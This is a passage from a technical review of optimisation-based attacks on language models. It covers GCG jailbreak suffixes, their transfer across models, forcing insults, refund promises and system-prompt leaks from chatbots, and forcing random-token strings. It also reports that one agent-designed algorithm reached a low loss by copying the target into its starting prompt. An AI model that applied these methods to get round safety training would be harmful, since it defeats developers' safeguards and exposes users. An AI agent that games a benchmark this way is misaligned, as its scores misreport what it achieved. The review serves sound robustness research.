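The targets so far are all fluent English, so they are suppressed outputs rather than unnatural ones. Even the exact harmful sentences resemble text that people post online, and many of them would be ordinary outputs for a pretrained model in the right context. The models, Vicuna and Llama-2, are also small and date from 2023. Developers have known about GCG since then, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the attacks would work on current systems.

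A very short attack can be enough when the target is only a few tokens long. In a profanity test by Geiping and colleagues, attacks of 8 or 16 tokens made Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zephyr and Hermes-Solar-10.7B produce a two-word insult 100 percent of the time, and InternLM-20B 90 percent. They were much less reliable on Llama-2-13B-Chat, at 43 percent, and Amber-Safe, at 33 percent. Another short prompt, shown separately, worked only 27 percent of the time.

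Each of these figures describes one selected prompt, not how often the search for such prompts succeeds. The scoring also gives credit for partial matches, so 43 percent doesn't necessarily mean that 43 percent of the replies contained the full insult. The results show that short attacks exist for several models, but the scores can't be used to rank the models by robustness.

Several of the prompts look like fragments of program code, and the model writes the insult as though it were the output of a command. Others leave a bracket open, which the model closes in its reply before returning to its usual polite manner. Geiping and colleagues interpret this as the model failing to distinguish the user's text from its own. Both devices place the insult in a context where it is less surprising. But Geiping and colleagues see no evidence that such devices are necessary, and one successful attack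 on Llama-2-7B-Chat used only non-Latin tokens.

Some of the prompts also contain the insult, either verbatim or with a letter changed, so those attacks rely partly on copying. The prompt for Amber-Safe, which has the lowest rate in the main list, contains nothing resembling the insult, but one example is not enough to show that the two are connected.

A system prompt can also suppress an output that would otherwise be unremarkable, such as a chatbot's promise of a refund. Geiping and colleagues wrote instructions for a car dealer's chatbot that forbade refunds, then used 64 attack tokens to make Llama-2-7B-Chat promise a full refund and ask for the customer's bank details. The attack succeeded 100 percent of the time. Attacks with the same aim succeeded 80 percent of the time on InternLM-20B and 41 percent on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model.

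When the attacks were restricted to punctuation and other non-alphabetic tokens, the success rate of the refund attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell to about 10 percent, while the attack that reveals system prompts still reached 80 percent. This is probably because the system-prompt attack only has to make the model start copying its context, whereas the refund attack has to produce exact wording that is not there. The successful refund attacks are full of misspelt pieces of the target sentence, which can't be written without letters.

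### Transfer to other models

An attack transfers if a prompt optimised on one model also works on another, which matters most for models whose weights are private.

Zou and colleagues (2023) described their attacks as transferable, and their results on commercial models drew much of the attention. They optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tested them on 388 harmful requests. The best single short suffix worked on 47.4 percent of the requests for GPT-3.5 and 34.5 percent for GPT-4, compared with 1.8 and 8.0 percent without a suffix. When they tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rates were 86.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 66.0 for PaLM-2, 47.9 for Claude 1, 46.9 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for Claude 2.

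There were already signs that this might not hold for models in general. Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have been easier targets because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that longer optimisation could harm transfer. In a 500-step run, success on other models rose in the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the source models kept falling slowly. The later steps apparently overfitted the suffix to the source models.

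Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested the transfer of adversarial suffixes on 13 open models. They optimised three suffixes on each of three sets of source models that had worked well in 2023, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, but the average increase was close to zero on all six models from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families.

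Those six had undergone preference optimisation, a form of post-training that uses comparisons between better and worse replies, while the other seven had learned mainly by imitating example replies. Suffixes optimised on the six also failed to transfer reliably, even between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, partly because many of them barely worked on the model they were optimised on. Three suffixes optimised directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its share of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points.

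It is less certain that preference optimisation itself provides the protection. Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by preference optimisation and one by imitation, and found them about equally vulnerable. Model size and the amount or quality of the training data may also matter.

These findings narrow the 2023 claim but don't show that the original measurements were wrong. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with the same settings, they got similar results on the open models that both papers covered. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They attribute their different conclusion to testing a wider range of models. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for the resistant models, not that such suffixes can't exist.

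Attacks that target exact strings transfer even less well. Hayase and colleagues optimised prompts to make one model output harmful strings, then ran the same prompts on another model. The success rate was 0.000 between Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B in both directions, and from Vicuna-7B to Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B. They compare this to image classifiers, where attacks that cause some error often transfer but attacks that cause a particular error rarely do, even with only 1,000 possible labels. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁷² different strings of 16 tokens.

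Errors at individual positions also accumulate. If each of the 16 target tokens independently has an 80 percent chance of remaining the most probable one when the prompt is used on a new model, all 16 do so in less than 3 percent of cases. A behaviour attack can still succeed despite most of these changes, because a reply with different wording still counts. Developers also train many models to refuse similar requests in similar ways, so a suffix that weakens refusal in one model has some chance of working on another. Two models are much less likely to predict the same sentence after a particular piece of gibberish.

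Hayase and colleagues' attack avoids this problem by checking its candidates on the model under attack. It forced Vicuna-7B to produce 38.8 percent of the target strings when it used Vicuna-13B to choose candidates and Vicuna-7B to compute their actual losses, and 79.1 percent when it used Vicuna-7B for both. Vicuna-13B was therefore useful for finding candidates, but the attack still needed Vicuna-7B's own probabilities to get every token right.

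## Raising unlikely tokens and unlikely sentences

Safety training makes harmful sentences unlikely, but a string can also be unlikely because it doesn't fit the text before it or because nobody would write it. To measure how much low probability hinders an attack, experimenters need targets with a range of probabilities. Single tokens are the simplest case, because an experimenter can rank the whole vocabulary by the model's probabilities and pick a target from any part of the ranking.

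### One token after a Wikipedia passage

Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage, they searched for a short prompt to put in front of it that would make a chosen token the most probable next token, so that greedy decoding would produce it. They tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, none of which is a chat model.

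For prompts of one to three tokens, they worked backwards from the passage, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the best. If that failed, they ran GCG with 4, 6, 8 and then 10 attack tokens, stopping at the first success.

They report the results as k-ε controllability. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of passages x₀ and targets y if

$$\Pr\left[\, y \notin R_k(x_0) \,\right] \leq \epsilon$$

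where R_k(x₀) is the reachable output set for prompts of at most k tokens placed before x₀. So ε is a ceiling on the share of pairs that no permitted prompt can solve. It describes a model and a dataset together, and the choice of targets changes it a great deal. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the search found a prompt of at most 10 tokens, with the number of pairs in brackets.

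| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97.2 (5,000) | 98.6 (5,000) | 97.0 (500) |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4 (1,875) | 85.5 (1,875) | 85.7 (750) |
| Any token, drawn uniformly | 46.4 (616) | not tested | not tested |

For Falcon-7b, the measured ε at ten tokens is therefore about 0.03, 0.11 or 0.54, depending on the row. The first row is the least surprising, since a language model often predicts the next token of a Wikipedia article without help. On these targets, the logarithm of ε fell roughly linearly as k grew, so each additional prompt token removed a similar fraction of the remaining failures. The second row rests on only 25 passages for each smaller model and 10 for Falcon-40b, each paired with all 75 tokens, so one difficult passage could account for dozens of failures.

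The third row is the one relevant to out-of-distribution outputs. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so we would expect fewer than one of the 616 random targets to be among the 75 most likely tokens. Yet the search succeeded for nearly half of the targets, and prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the most likely.

A token's prior probability only loosely predicts how hard it is to force. The search's success rate fell from 97 to 46 percent as the targets became less likely. But among the random targets that the search reached, a token's initial rank had almost no relation to the length of prompt it needed. Tokens with low surprisal before the attack never needed long prompts, but surprisal was otherwise a poor predictor of prompt length in all three datasets. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that low prior likelihood can't rule a token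 out of the reachable set. However, the comparison of rank and prompt length leaves out the 54 percent of random targets that the search missed. If those were mostly the lowest-ranked tokens, rank would matter more than the comparison suggests.

Bhargava and colleagues call the missed targets unreachable, but their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Each GCG run lasted 34 steps with 768 candidates per step, or about 26,000 candidate prompts, a tenth of what Zou and colleagues tested in a full run. The search probably missed prompts that would have produced some of these targets. Bhargava and colleagues' unreachability theorem covers only a single attention layer. *GenCtrl* (2026), a later toolkit built on the same control-theoretic ideas, estimates reachable sets by sampling and gives probabilistic guarantees for its estimates.

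### Whole sentences from gibberish

Forcing a whole sentence is much harder than controlling one token. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and James Zou, 2024) used GCG to force 800 short texts, 200 from each of four sources: opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, first sentences of corporate emails, and harmful strings collected earlier by Andy Zou, who led the work on GCG, and his colleagues. Each user message consisted entirely of 20 attack tokens, and each search ran for 1,000 steps with 256 candidates per step. An attack succeeded if the model's reply under greedy decoding contained the target text. The table gives success rates in percent.

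| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66 | 40 | 35 | 81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71 | 44 | 35 | 77 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40 | 29 | 20 | 55 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30 | 13 | 13 | 42 |

These rates may be slightly too high, because two of the attacks that Cherepanova and Zou list as successful didn't produce the exact target. Llama-2-7B-Chat left out the word "competitive" in a sentence about a rower and added "any" to a line from an email. Still, the rates for harmful strings are close to the 88 and 57 percent that Zou and colleagues measured on the two 7B models.

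The attack succeeded much less often on longer targets. For targets of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded 91 percent of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71 percent on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20 and 10 percent, respectively. A longer attack prompt partly offset this drop. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, going from 20 to 30 attack tokens raised success from 40 to 67 percent on the Wikipedia sentences and from 29 to 47 percent on the headlines.

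The evidence on target probability is weaker. Cherepanova and Zou measured it by perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal per token, and expected texts with low perplexity to be easier to force. On average, the Wikipedia sentences and harmful strings did have the lowest perplexity and the highest success rates. But the four datasets also differ in topic and style, and there was no clear trend across individual texts. In support of their expectation, they cite the more extreme case of random-token strings, which their attack almost never forced.

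The lack of a trend across individual texts is consistent with what Bhargava and colleagues found for single tokens. This may be because an attack can find a context where an improbable sentence is fairly natural. The prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki" and "ipedia", which never occur in the targets, and some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title". Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompts exploit what the model has learned about where such texts appear. On average, a prompt also contained about two of the target's tokens, but prompts with more of them did not succeed significantly more often.

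### Harmful and harmless targets

All four models were easier to force into producing harmful strings than Wikipedia sentences, headlines or emails. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced 55 percent of the harmful strings and 40 percent of the Wikipedia sentences. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that alignment training doesn't carry over to out-of-distribution prompts.

The comparison can't establish that much, because the harmful strings were not matched to the harmless ones in length or perplexity. According to Cherepanova and Zou, datasets with lower perplexity are easier to force, and the harmful strings had some of the lowest perplexity. Safety training might have made them considerably harder to force but still easier than a corporate email full of names and deal terms. Isolating its effect would require harmless strings that were equally long and equally probable under the pretrained model.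 The results do show that safety training did not make these strings especially hard to force.

### Text the model was trained to forget

A developer can also try to remove specific knowledge from a model, which is called unlearning. Cherepanova and Zou attacked a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They compiled 60 target texts about the books from Wikipedia and answers to trivia questions, and forced the model to produce 36 percent of them, compared with 66 percent for the original model. Fine-tuning had also raised the targets' average perplexity, so they conclude that unlearning makes the content harder to elicit, but not impossible.

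*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* reports a smaller effect. When the search could vary the prompt's length, models that had supposedly unlearned a text still reproduced it from prompts not much longer than before. The two results are compatible, because if unlearning adds a few tokens to the shortest prompt that works, the ratio of text length to prompt length barely changes, but many attacks with a fixed budget of 20 tokens will fail.

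Neither result shows how much information about the books remains in the model, because an attack can force the model to produce a sentence it never learned. For example, some of the 60 target sentences are wrong about the books. One gives Hermione a white cat named Snowy, but her cat is ginger and called Crookshanks.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that a gradient-based search can force a model to produce a sentence that was not in its training data. They searched for prompts that were shorter than their target sentences. On Llama 2 13B, they succeeded with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. They argue that success on a training text means little until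 the same procedure has failed on comparable text from outside the training data. The Brunson sentence is only one example, and it is ordinary English rather than gibberish.

### How easily the prompts break

The gibberish prompts are fragile. Cherepanova and Zou write in their introduction that removing a single token lowers the success rate to below 20 percent. In their detailed results, they make the slightly weaker claim that removing or replacing one token broke over 70 percent of the prompts that had worked. Altering two or more tokens broke over 90 percent, rearranging at least four broke over 95 percent, and removing all punctuation broke 97 percent.

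One reason may be that the target tokens are often only slightly more probable than the alternatives. After the gibberish prompts, the Wikipedia targets had an average surprisal of 0.60 per token on Llama-2-7B-Chat, equivalent to a probability of about 0.55 each. Greedy decoding can still reproduce such a sentence, but a small change to the prompt can easily make a different token the most probable at some point, and the model then continues from different text.

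Cherepanova and Zou compared these values with a plain request to repeat the target sentence. On Vicuna-7B the request worked better than gibberish, with an average surprisal per token on the Wikipedia sentences of 0.09 for the request and 0.26 for gibberish. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it worked worse, at 1.9 against 0.60. Llama may still be good at copying. If it tends to begin with a few words of its own, such as "Sure, here it is", the first target token is very improbable at the start of the reply, even if the sentence follows right after those words.

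### Harmful openings without a request

*On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) studies how hard it is to find a meaningless prompt that makes a chat model begin a harmful answer, a problem the paper calls junking. Unlike in an ordinary jailbreak, the user's message contains only optimised tokens and no request, so those tokens have to elicit the topic as well as make the model willing to help.

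Rando and Vaiter's method uses no gradients. It starts from 100 exclamation marks and goes through the positions in order, trying five random tokens from the whole vocabulary at each one. It accepts the best of the five only if the token-forcing loss falls. With a budget of 100,000 evaluations, it can try about 1,000 random tokens at each position. They ran it on four chat models, using response openings for 50 harmful requests as targets.

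| Model | Success rate (percent) | Mean evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 52 | 49,182 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62 | 33,536 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 64 | 38,229 |
| Mistral-7B | 90 | 18,272 |

Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored the replies from 1 to 10 for harmfulness and for coherence with the target. An attack counted as a success if any reply during the search scored 10 on both, so the success rates can include replies that don't match the target's wording exactly. Rando and Vaiter separately compared the final replies with the targets letter by letter. The median difference was close to zero on every model, though Gemma-7B had more large differences than the others.

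Junking was harder than jailbreaking. Earlier jailbreaking work with a similar random search succeeded on every request with far fewer evaluations, but it started from a carefully written template containing the request and optimised a suffix of around 20 tokens. Rando and Vaiter tried prompts of 10 to 200 tokens and found that 100 worked best overall. At 200 tokens, the loss fell a little further, but some models matched the targets less closely.

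The targets are fluent English sentences that agree to help with something. They are unlikely because of safety training and the absence of any request, not because the text itself is improbable. Rando and Vaiter measured perplexity for the prompts, which were far less probable than ordinary conversations, but did not report it for the targets. The study is evidence that an attack can succeed without gradients or a meaningful prompt when the target is suppressed text, but it leaves open whether the same search would work for unnatural text.

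Rando and Vaiter interpret the prompts as "natural backdoors", triggers that training created by accident, but the results do not establish this. With a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, so it would not be surprising if some of them led to almost any short English sentence, whether or not training had anything to do with harm. The low probability of the prompts shows that they are unusual but not where their effect comes from. Attacking a set of harmless openings in the same way would have been a useful control. Cooper and colleagues make the equivalent point about memorisation, and Cherepanova and Zou found that harmless sentences could be forced too.

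### Why control over one token does not add up

Bhargava and colleagues could make nearly half of all tokens the most probable next token, using at most ten prompt tokens. Each success used its own prompt, but an attacker who wants a long string has to choose one prompt before the model writes anything. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker could force a long string by forcing its tokens one after another.

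Suppose the target is the two tokens A B, and the attacker may use only two prompts. After the first prompt, the model writes A and then C. After the second it writes D, although it would have continued with B if A had been in place. For each target token there is a prompt that makes it the most probable at its position, but neither prompt produces A B. In general, let Sᵢ be the set of prompts after which tᵢ is the most probable token, given that t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ are already there. Greedy decoding produces the whole string only after prompts in the intersection

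$$S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_T$$

which can be empty even if none of the sets is. Experiments on single tokens show only that many of the individual sets have members.

An attacker who could replace the prompt after every token would avoid this problem. Each step would be a new single-token attack, with the text written so far in place of the Wikipedia passage. But failures would still accumulate. If Falcon-7b's rates applied independently at each of 16 steps, the attacker would complete 63 percent of strings made of true next tokens, but only about five in a million strings of uniformly drawn tokens. The attacker would also have used up to 160 prompt tokens to produce 16 output tokens, whereas an ordinary attack has to produce all 16 with one prompt of perhaps 20 tokens.

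Cherepanova and Zou's results on target length suggest that each additional target token makes the others harder to force, because they all depend on the same 20 attack tokens. If every additional target token carried the same independent risk of failure, success rates of 91 and 71 percent at 10 tokens would imply about 81 and 47 percent at 22. The measured rates for targets above 22 tokens were below 20 and 10 percent. The length groups are broad, but even if the long targets were four times the length of the short ones, the predicted rates would be 69 and 25 percent. Long and short targets may also differ in other ways, so this is not proof, but it fits the finding that ten more attack tokens raised success substantially.

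Another explanation, from Cherepanova and Zou, is that a gibberish prompt mainly influences the first few tokens, because later tokens depend increasingly on the text already written. One of their failed attacks targeted a sentence about an album by the pop group Glukoza. Vicuna-7B correctly wrote "Moskva is the second and final studio album by Russian" and then named a different band. The prompt and the start of the sentence were enough to produce a standard encyclopedia phrase, but not to determine which of many possible bands came next.

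In the album sentence the main obstacle was the name, but it can also be the first token. *AmpleGCG* (2024), which trains a model to generate jailbreak suffixes, examines suffixes that reached a low loss but failed to jailbreak the model. Given the earlier target tokens, the model ranked nearly every target token at or near the top. The exception was the first token, which remained improbable because the model was more likely to begin a refusal. Giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss did not solve the problem.

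Both targets contain long stretches that the model can complete with little help from the prompt, because the earlier words make the later ones predictable. The attack only has to find a prompt that determines the few uncertain positions. When the target is a string of random tokens, the first fifteen don't help predict the sixteenth, so the prompt has to determine every position.

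## Forcing strings of random tokens

When an attack fails to force a string of random tokens, either no permitted prompt produces the string or the search missed one that does. Researchers first encountered this ambiguity with much easier targets.

### Targets with a known solution

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, 2023) used 30 attack tokens to try to make language models write one to three tokens of toxic text. The paper came out a month before GCG, so they used two older attacks, GBDA (the relaxation described earlier) and ARCA (a token-swapping search that generalises HotFlip). Neither attack succeeded more than 8 percent of the time on Vicuna, which means either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

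To find out which, they built test cases that certainly had a solution. They used GPT-2, which is small enough for a brute-force search.

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia.
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, up to a million, and record what GPT-2 writes after each one.
3. Keep the text if GPT-2 nearly always continues it in the same way but makes a few exceptions.
4. Use the rarest continuation as the target, and see whether an attack can find any sequence that produces it.

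For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if an open bracket comes just before "Barack", the model may close the bracket instead. The closing bracket is therefore a rare target that some prompt is known to produce.

Carlini and colleagues fixed the frequency of their targets at one in a million and varied the number of attack tokens from 2 to 20. ARCA solved 11.1 percent of the cases and GBDA 3.1 percent. When the attacks could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution, the rates rose only to 30.6 and 9.5 percent. The attacks were failing on problems that had many solutions. If one sequence in a million works, random guessing would solve 11 percent of the cases after about 118,000 guesses, fewer than half the prompts that a standard GCG run tests.

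These targets were rare but not unnatural, since GPT-2 had already produced each one when prompted with a few tokens followed by ordinary Wikipedia text. Carlini and colleagues chose targets from the model's outputs because even brute force might not have found a prompt for a target picked in advance. Their test therefore can't show whether a prompt can make the model output random strings, but it shows that a failed attack is poor evidence of a robust model. They conjectured that a better attack might work on aligned models, and GCG's results on Vicuna soon supported this.

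### Fifteen digits

In their numbers test, Geiping and colleagues used 256 attack tokens to force the model to output a 15-digit number. Their GCG runs lasted between 500 and 3,000 steps with 512 candidates per step, so a 3,000-step run could test about 1.5 million prompts.

They then varied the lengths of the target and the attack to see how one depends on the other. They expected the number of attack tokens needed to be proportional to the length of the target, and the results broadly supported this. But GCG's random choices made the results noisy, and the attack may have to grow faster than the target. In that case, the model's context window would limit how much text an attacker could force.

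Geiping and colleagues warn that the relationship depends strongly on the quality of the optimiser, and suggest repeating the test with others. Their caution is justified because the information the prompt has to specify grows only in proportion to the target's length, by 2.3 nats per random digit. If the resources the attack needs grow faster than that, a harder search is the more likely cause. Giving credit for partial matches also makes the results harder to interpret. A reply that gets 12 consecutive digits right and then goes wrong scores 80 percent, although the attack has not forced the number.

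Fifteen random digits are much less surprising to a language model than fifteen random tokens. Llama-2's tokeniser gives each digit its own token, so both targets have the same length. But once a prompt has led the model to write digits, there are only ten likely tokens at each position, and the whole number has a surprisal of about 35 nats. Fifteen tokens drawn at random from Llama-2's full vocabulary of 32,000 have an average surprisal of at least 156 nats. By this measure, the number is about as hard to force as three or four random tokens. Digits are also among the most common tokens in the training data, while many tokens in the vocabulary are rare.

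Making a model write gibberish is much easier when the attacker doesn't need a specific string. In another experiment, Geiping and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat write excessively long replies, using 64 attack tokens and a target that repeated a two-word greeting 24 times. The average reply grew from 128 tokens to 6,019. After some repetitions of the greeting, the text turned into gibberish and kept going. The model drew each token of this gibberish from its own distribution, so the prompt did not have to specify any of it, whereas a random-token target specifies every token.

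### Ten random tokens

*Claudini*, released in March 2026, tested attacks that force models to output strings of random tokens. Each target was ten tokens drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary, excluding control tokens and sequences that would change if written out as text and tokenised again. The attack consisted of 15 tokens, which could be anything in the vocabulary, and the prompt contained nothing else except the model's chat format.

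The researchers chose random targets to compare search algorithms. A fluent target lets an algorithm benefit from tricks such as concentrating on the first word of a compliant answer, whereas random tokens have no structure to exploit. For the same reason, they removed the jailbreak-specific parts of earlier methods. For example, PGD originally gave the first target token five times the weight of the others, but they weighted all the tokens equally. They caution that a method that does poorly on this test may still be good for jailbreaking.

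Every attack had the same budget of 10¹⁷ floating-point operations. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so for a 7-billion-parameter model with 25 tokens of prompt and target, the budget allows nearly 300,000 forward passes. That is slightly more than a full GCG run uses in Zou and colleagues' configuration.

The researchers compared three groups of attacks. The first was the 33 earlier methods with their usual settings. For the second, they tuned 25 of these methods on Qwen-2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, using 100 trials each of Optuna, a program that searches automatically for good settings. AI agents designed the third group. An agent could read the code and results of the earlier methods, write a new algorithm, run it on five training targets and use the result to plan the next attempt. The algorithm, not the agent, produced the prompts. The final comparison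 used targets that had not been used in the Optuna tuning or shown to the agents.

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest earlier method in the main comparison was the GCG variant by Li and colleagues that gives less weight to the update path when it computes the gradient. Its average loss on these held-out targets was 4.02, which tuning reduced to 2.45. Tuning a close relative of the method gave 2.24. The best algorithm that Claude Opus 4.6 designed, its 82nd version, reached 0.26. One algorithm by GPT-5.5 reached 0.04, but it did so by placing the target in the starting prompt.

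Among the other agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude with a loss of 0.24. GPT-5.5's best algorithm without copying reached 2.10, only slightly better than the tuned earlier methods, and GLM-5.1's reached 3.64, worse than those methods.

### From losses to probabilities

A loss of 0.26 implies a very different probability for the complete string depending on whether it is the total for the ten tokens or the average per token. *Claudini* defines the loss as a sum in its main text, but the algorithm in its appendix divides by the number of target tokens.

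| Attack on Qwen-2.5-7B | Loss | Probability of the string if the loss is a sum | If it is an average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method | 4.02 | 1.8 percent | 3 in 10¹⁸ |
| The same method, tuned | 2.45 | 8.6 percent | 2 in 10¹¹ |
| Best algorithm by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 77 percent | 7 percent |
| GPT-5.5's copying algorithm | 0.04 | 96 percent | 67 percent |

The results of the worst methods indicate that the losses are per-token averages. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so a prompt chosen without knowledge of the target leaves each random token with an average surprisal of at least 11.9, or 119 for ten tokens. Many of the weaker methods ended with losses between 11 and 13, and the worst with 18.1. If these were sums, even the worst of the 33 methods would have given every random token a probability of about 16 percent, which is far too high for a failed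 search. The losses make sense as averages because they would then mean that the search achieved almost nothing.

A loss can exceed 11.9 because a chat model puts most of its probability on the usual ways to begin a reply.

On the per-token reading, Claude's best algorithm gave the target tokens a geometric mean probability of about 77 percent, and the surprisal of the whole string fell from about 119 to 2.6. At that total, greedy decoding would get at most three tokens wrong, because each wrong token contributes at least 0.69.

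Sampling would probably produce the strings more often than the 7 percent in the table. That figure is for a string with the average loss, but losses varied a lot between targets, with a standard deviation of 0.4. For example, if eight of ten targets had a loss of 0.05 and the other two had 1.1, the average would be 0.26 and the standard deviation about 0.4, matching the measured values. Sampling would then produce each of the first eight strings 61 percent of the time and the other two almost never, for an overall rate of 49 percent. Greedy decoding would produce all of the first eight.

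*Claudini* doesn't report how many of the random strings the models produced exactly. In experiments by Zou and colleagues on fluent strings, the exact-match rate was 57 percent at an average loss of 0.3 and 3 percent at 0.9. If random strings behave similarly, Claude's algorithm would force somewhat more than half of its targets on Qwen, and the earlier methods would force almost none. This is only a guess, because the models, the lengths and the kinds of string all differ.

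### Results on five models

*Claudini* also tested the attacks on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which the agents had used during development, and on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which they had not. The table gives the average loss per token on held-out targets. The rows for the best earlier method show whichever method did best on each model. The first row is log V, the surprisal when every token is equally likely. The Qwen figures differ slightly from those above, as they do in *Claudini* itself.

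| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (even spread) | 11.9 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 |
| Best earlier method | 4.04 | 3.41 | 2.93 | 0.27 | 2.15 |
| Best earlier method, tuned | 2.24 | 3.05 | 2.44 | 0.87 | 2.01 |
| Claude's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| Claude's version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

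At least one attack came close to forcing the average target on Qwen, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but none did on Gemma-7B or Llama-2-7B. The lowest loss on Gemma-7B corresponds to a probability of about 8 in 10¹¹ for a ten-token string, and the lowest on Llama-2-7B to about 6 in 10¹⁴. These figures also depend on averages, so some individual targets may have been much easier, but these searches clearly could not force most random strings on Llama-2.

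Claude's algorithms had the lowest average loss over all five models, at 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. But on Llama-2-7B, ordinary GCG with tuned settings did better than any of them, and on Gemma-2-2B, ADC, the relaxation by Hu and colleagues, did best without any tuning.

Gemma-2-2B's small size also helped the attacker, regardless of the model's robustness. The compute budget was fixed, so a model with 2 billion parameters allowed about three and a half times as many forward passes as one with 7 billion. This may partly explain why nearly every method that made any progress did best on Gemma-2-2B.

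Vocabulary size doesn't explain the differences. Llama-2 has the smallest vocabulary of the five models, so its random targets require the least information, yet it was the hardest for Claude's algorithms. A more likely explanation is that these algorithms build on ADC, which performed poorly on Llama-2 from the start, with a loss of 6.63. Tuning ADC on Qwen raised its loss on Llama-2 to 10.89, which is no better than giving every token equal probability.

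The results on Llama-2 agree with those of Cherepanova and Zou, who found that GCG almost never made Vicuna and Llama-2 chat models output random strings. At GCG's loss of 4.15 per token, a ten-token string has a probability of about e^-41, so exact matches should be extremely rare.

All five models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. *Claudini* did not try to force random strings out of a larger or newer model. The algorithms that the agents developed on random tokens also outperformed earlier methods on other attack tasks.

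### Which searches work on random tokens

Four of the 33 earlier methods use no gradients, and they made little progress on random tokens. Their losses on Qwen were between 10.8 and 15.4, while a uniform distribution over the vocabulary gives 11.9. The best of them was about 1.7 nats below uniform on Llama-2 and 2.5 below on Gemma-2-2B. Rando and Vaiter's random search did better on harmful openings, but it could adjust 100 tokens and its targets were fluent. With only 15 tokens to adjust, a search that doesn't use gradients to pick promising swaps will rarely find one that helps.

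Using gradients did not guarantee a low loss. On Qwen, AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ all ended with losses near 12, and ARCA reached 12.3. ARCA and GBDA had failed most of the known-solution tests in 2023, and they were still among the weaker methods on Qwen three years later. ARCA's results varied widely between models, though, and its loss on Gemma-2-2B was 1.28, lower than GCG's.

*Claudini* also included an adapted version of the attack by Geisler and colleagues, which samples replies and favours prompts whose replies score well. The adaptation replaced the harmfulness judge with a reward for each position where a reply matched the target. Its loss was 16.1 on Qwen and 13.8 on Llama-2, worse than if every token had been given equal probability. This fits the earlier point that sampling helps little when almost no reply comes closer to the target than the others. The adaptation also used fewer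 forward passes per step, so the reward may not fully explain the result.

The best algorithms from Claude and Kimi combined ADC's relaxed search with the reduced gradient that Li and colleagues had introduced for GCG. The agents arrived at this combination independently. Both reduced the gradient less than Li and colleagues had, multiplying it by 0.85 and 0.70 instead of 0.5, and started the search from fewer points than ADC's default of 16.

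In Claude's early attempts, much depended on combining ADC with the reduced gradient. Its first algorithm merged several improvements to GCG and had a loss of 5.2 on the training targets. The sixth version, the first to use the combination, reached 0.54 after some adjustment of its settings. Further adjustments and a change in how the algorithm adds up the losses from its starting points reduced this to 0.12. Other reasonable-sounding ideas failed completely. For example, when Claude let the limit on the number of tokens in a mixture vary by position in the prompt, the loss was 12.1, about the same as with no attack.

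The improvement was smaller on held-out targets than on the training targets, as is usual when a designer picks the best of many versions. The loss of Claude's best algorithm rose from 0.12 on the training targets to 0.26 on the held-out ones, and that of the tuned version of Li and colleagues' method rose from 1.70 to 2.45. Since its held-out loss was still low, Claude's algorithm can't have relied on peculiarities of the five training strings.

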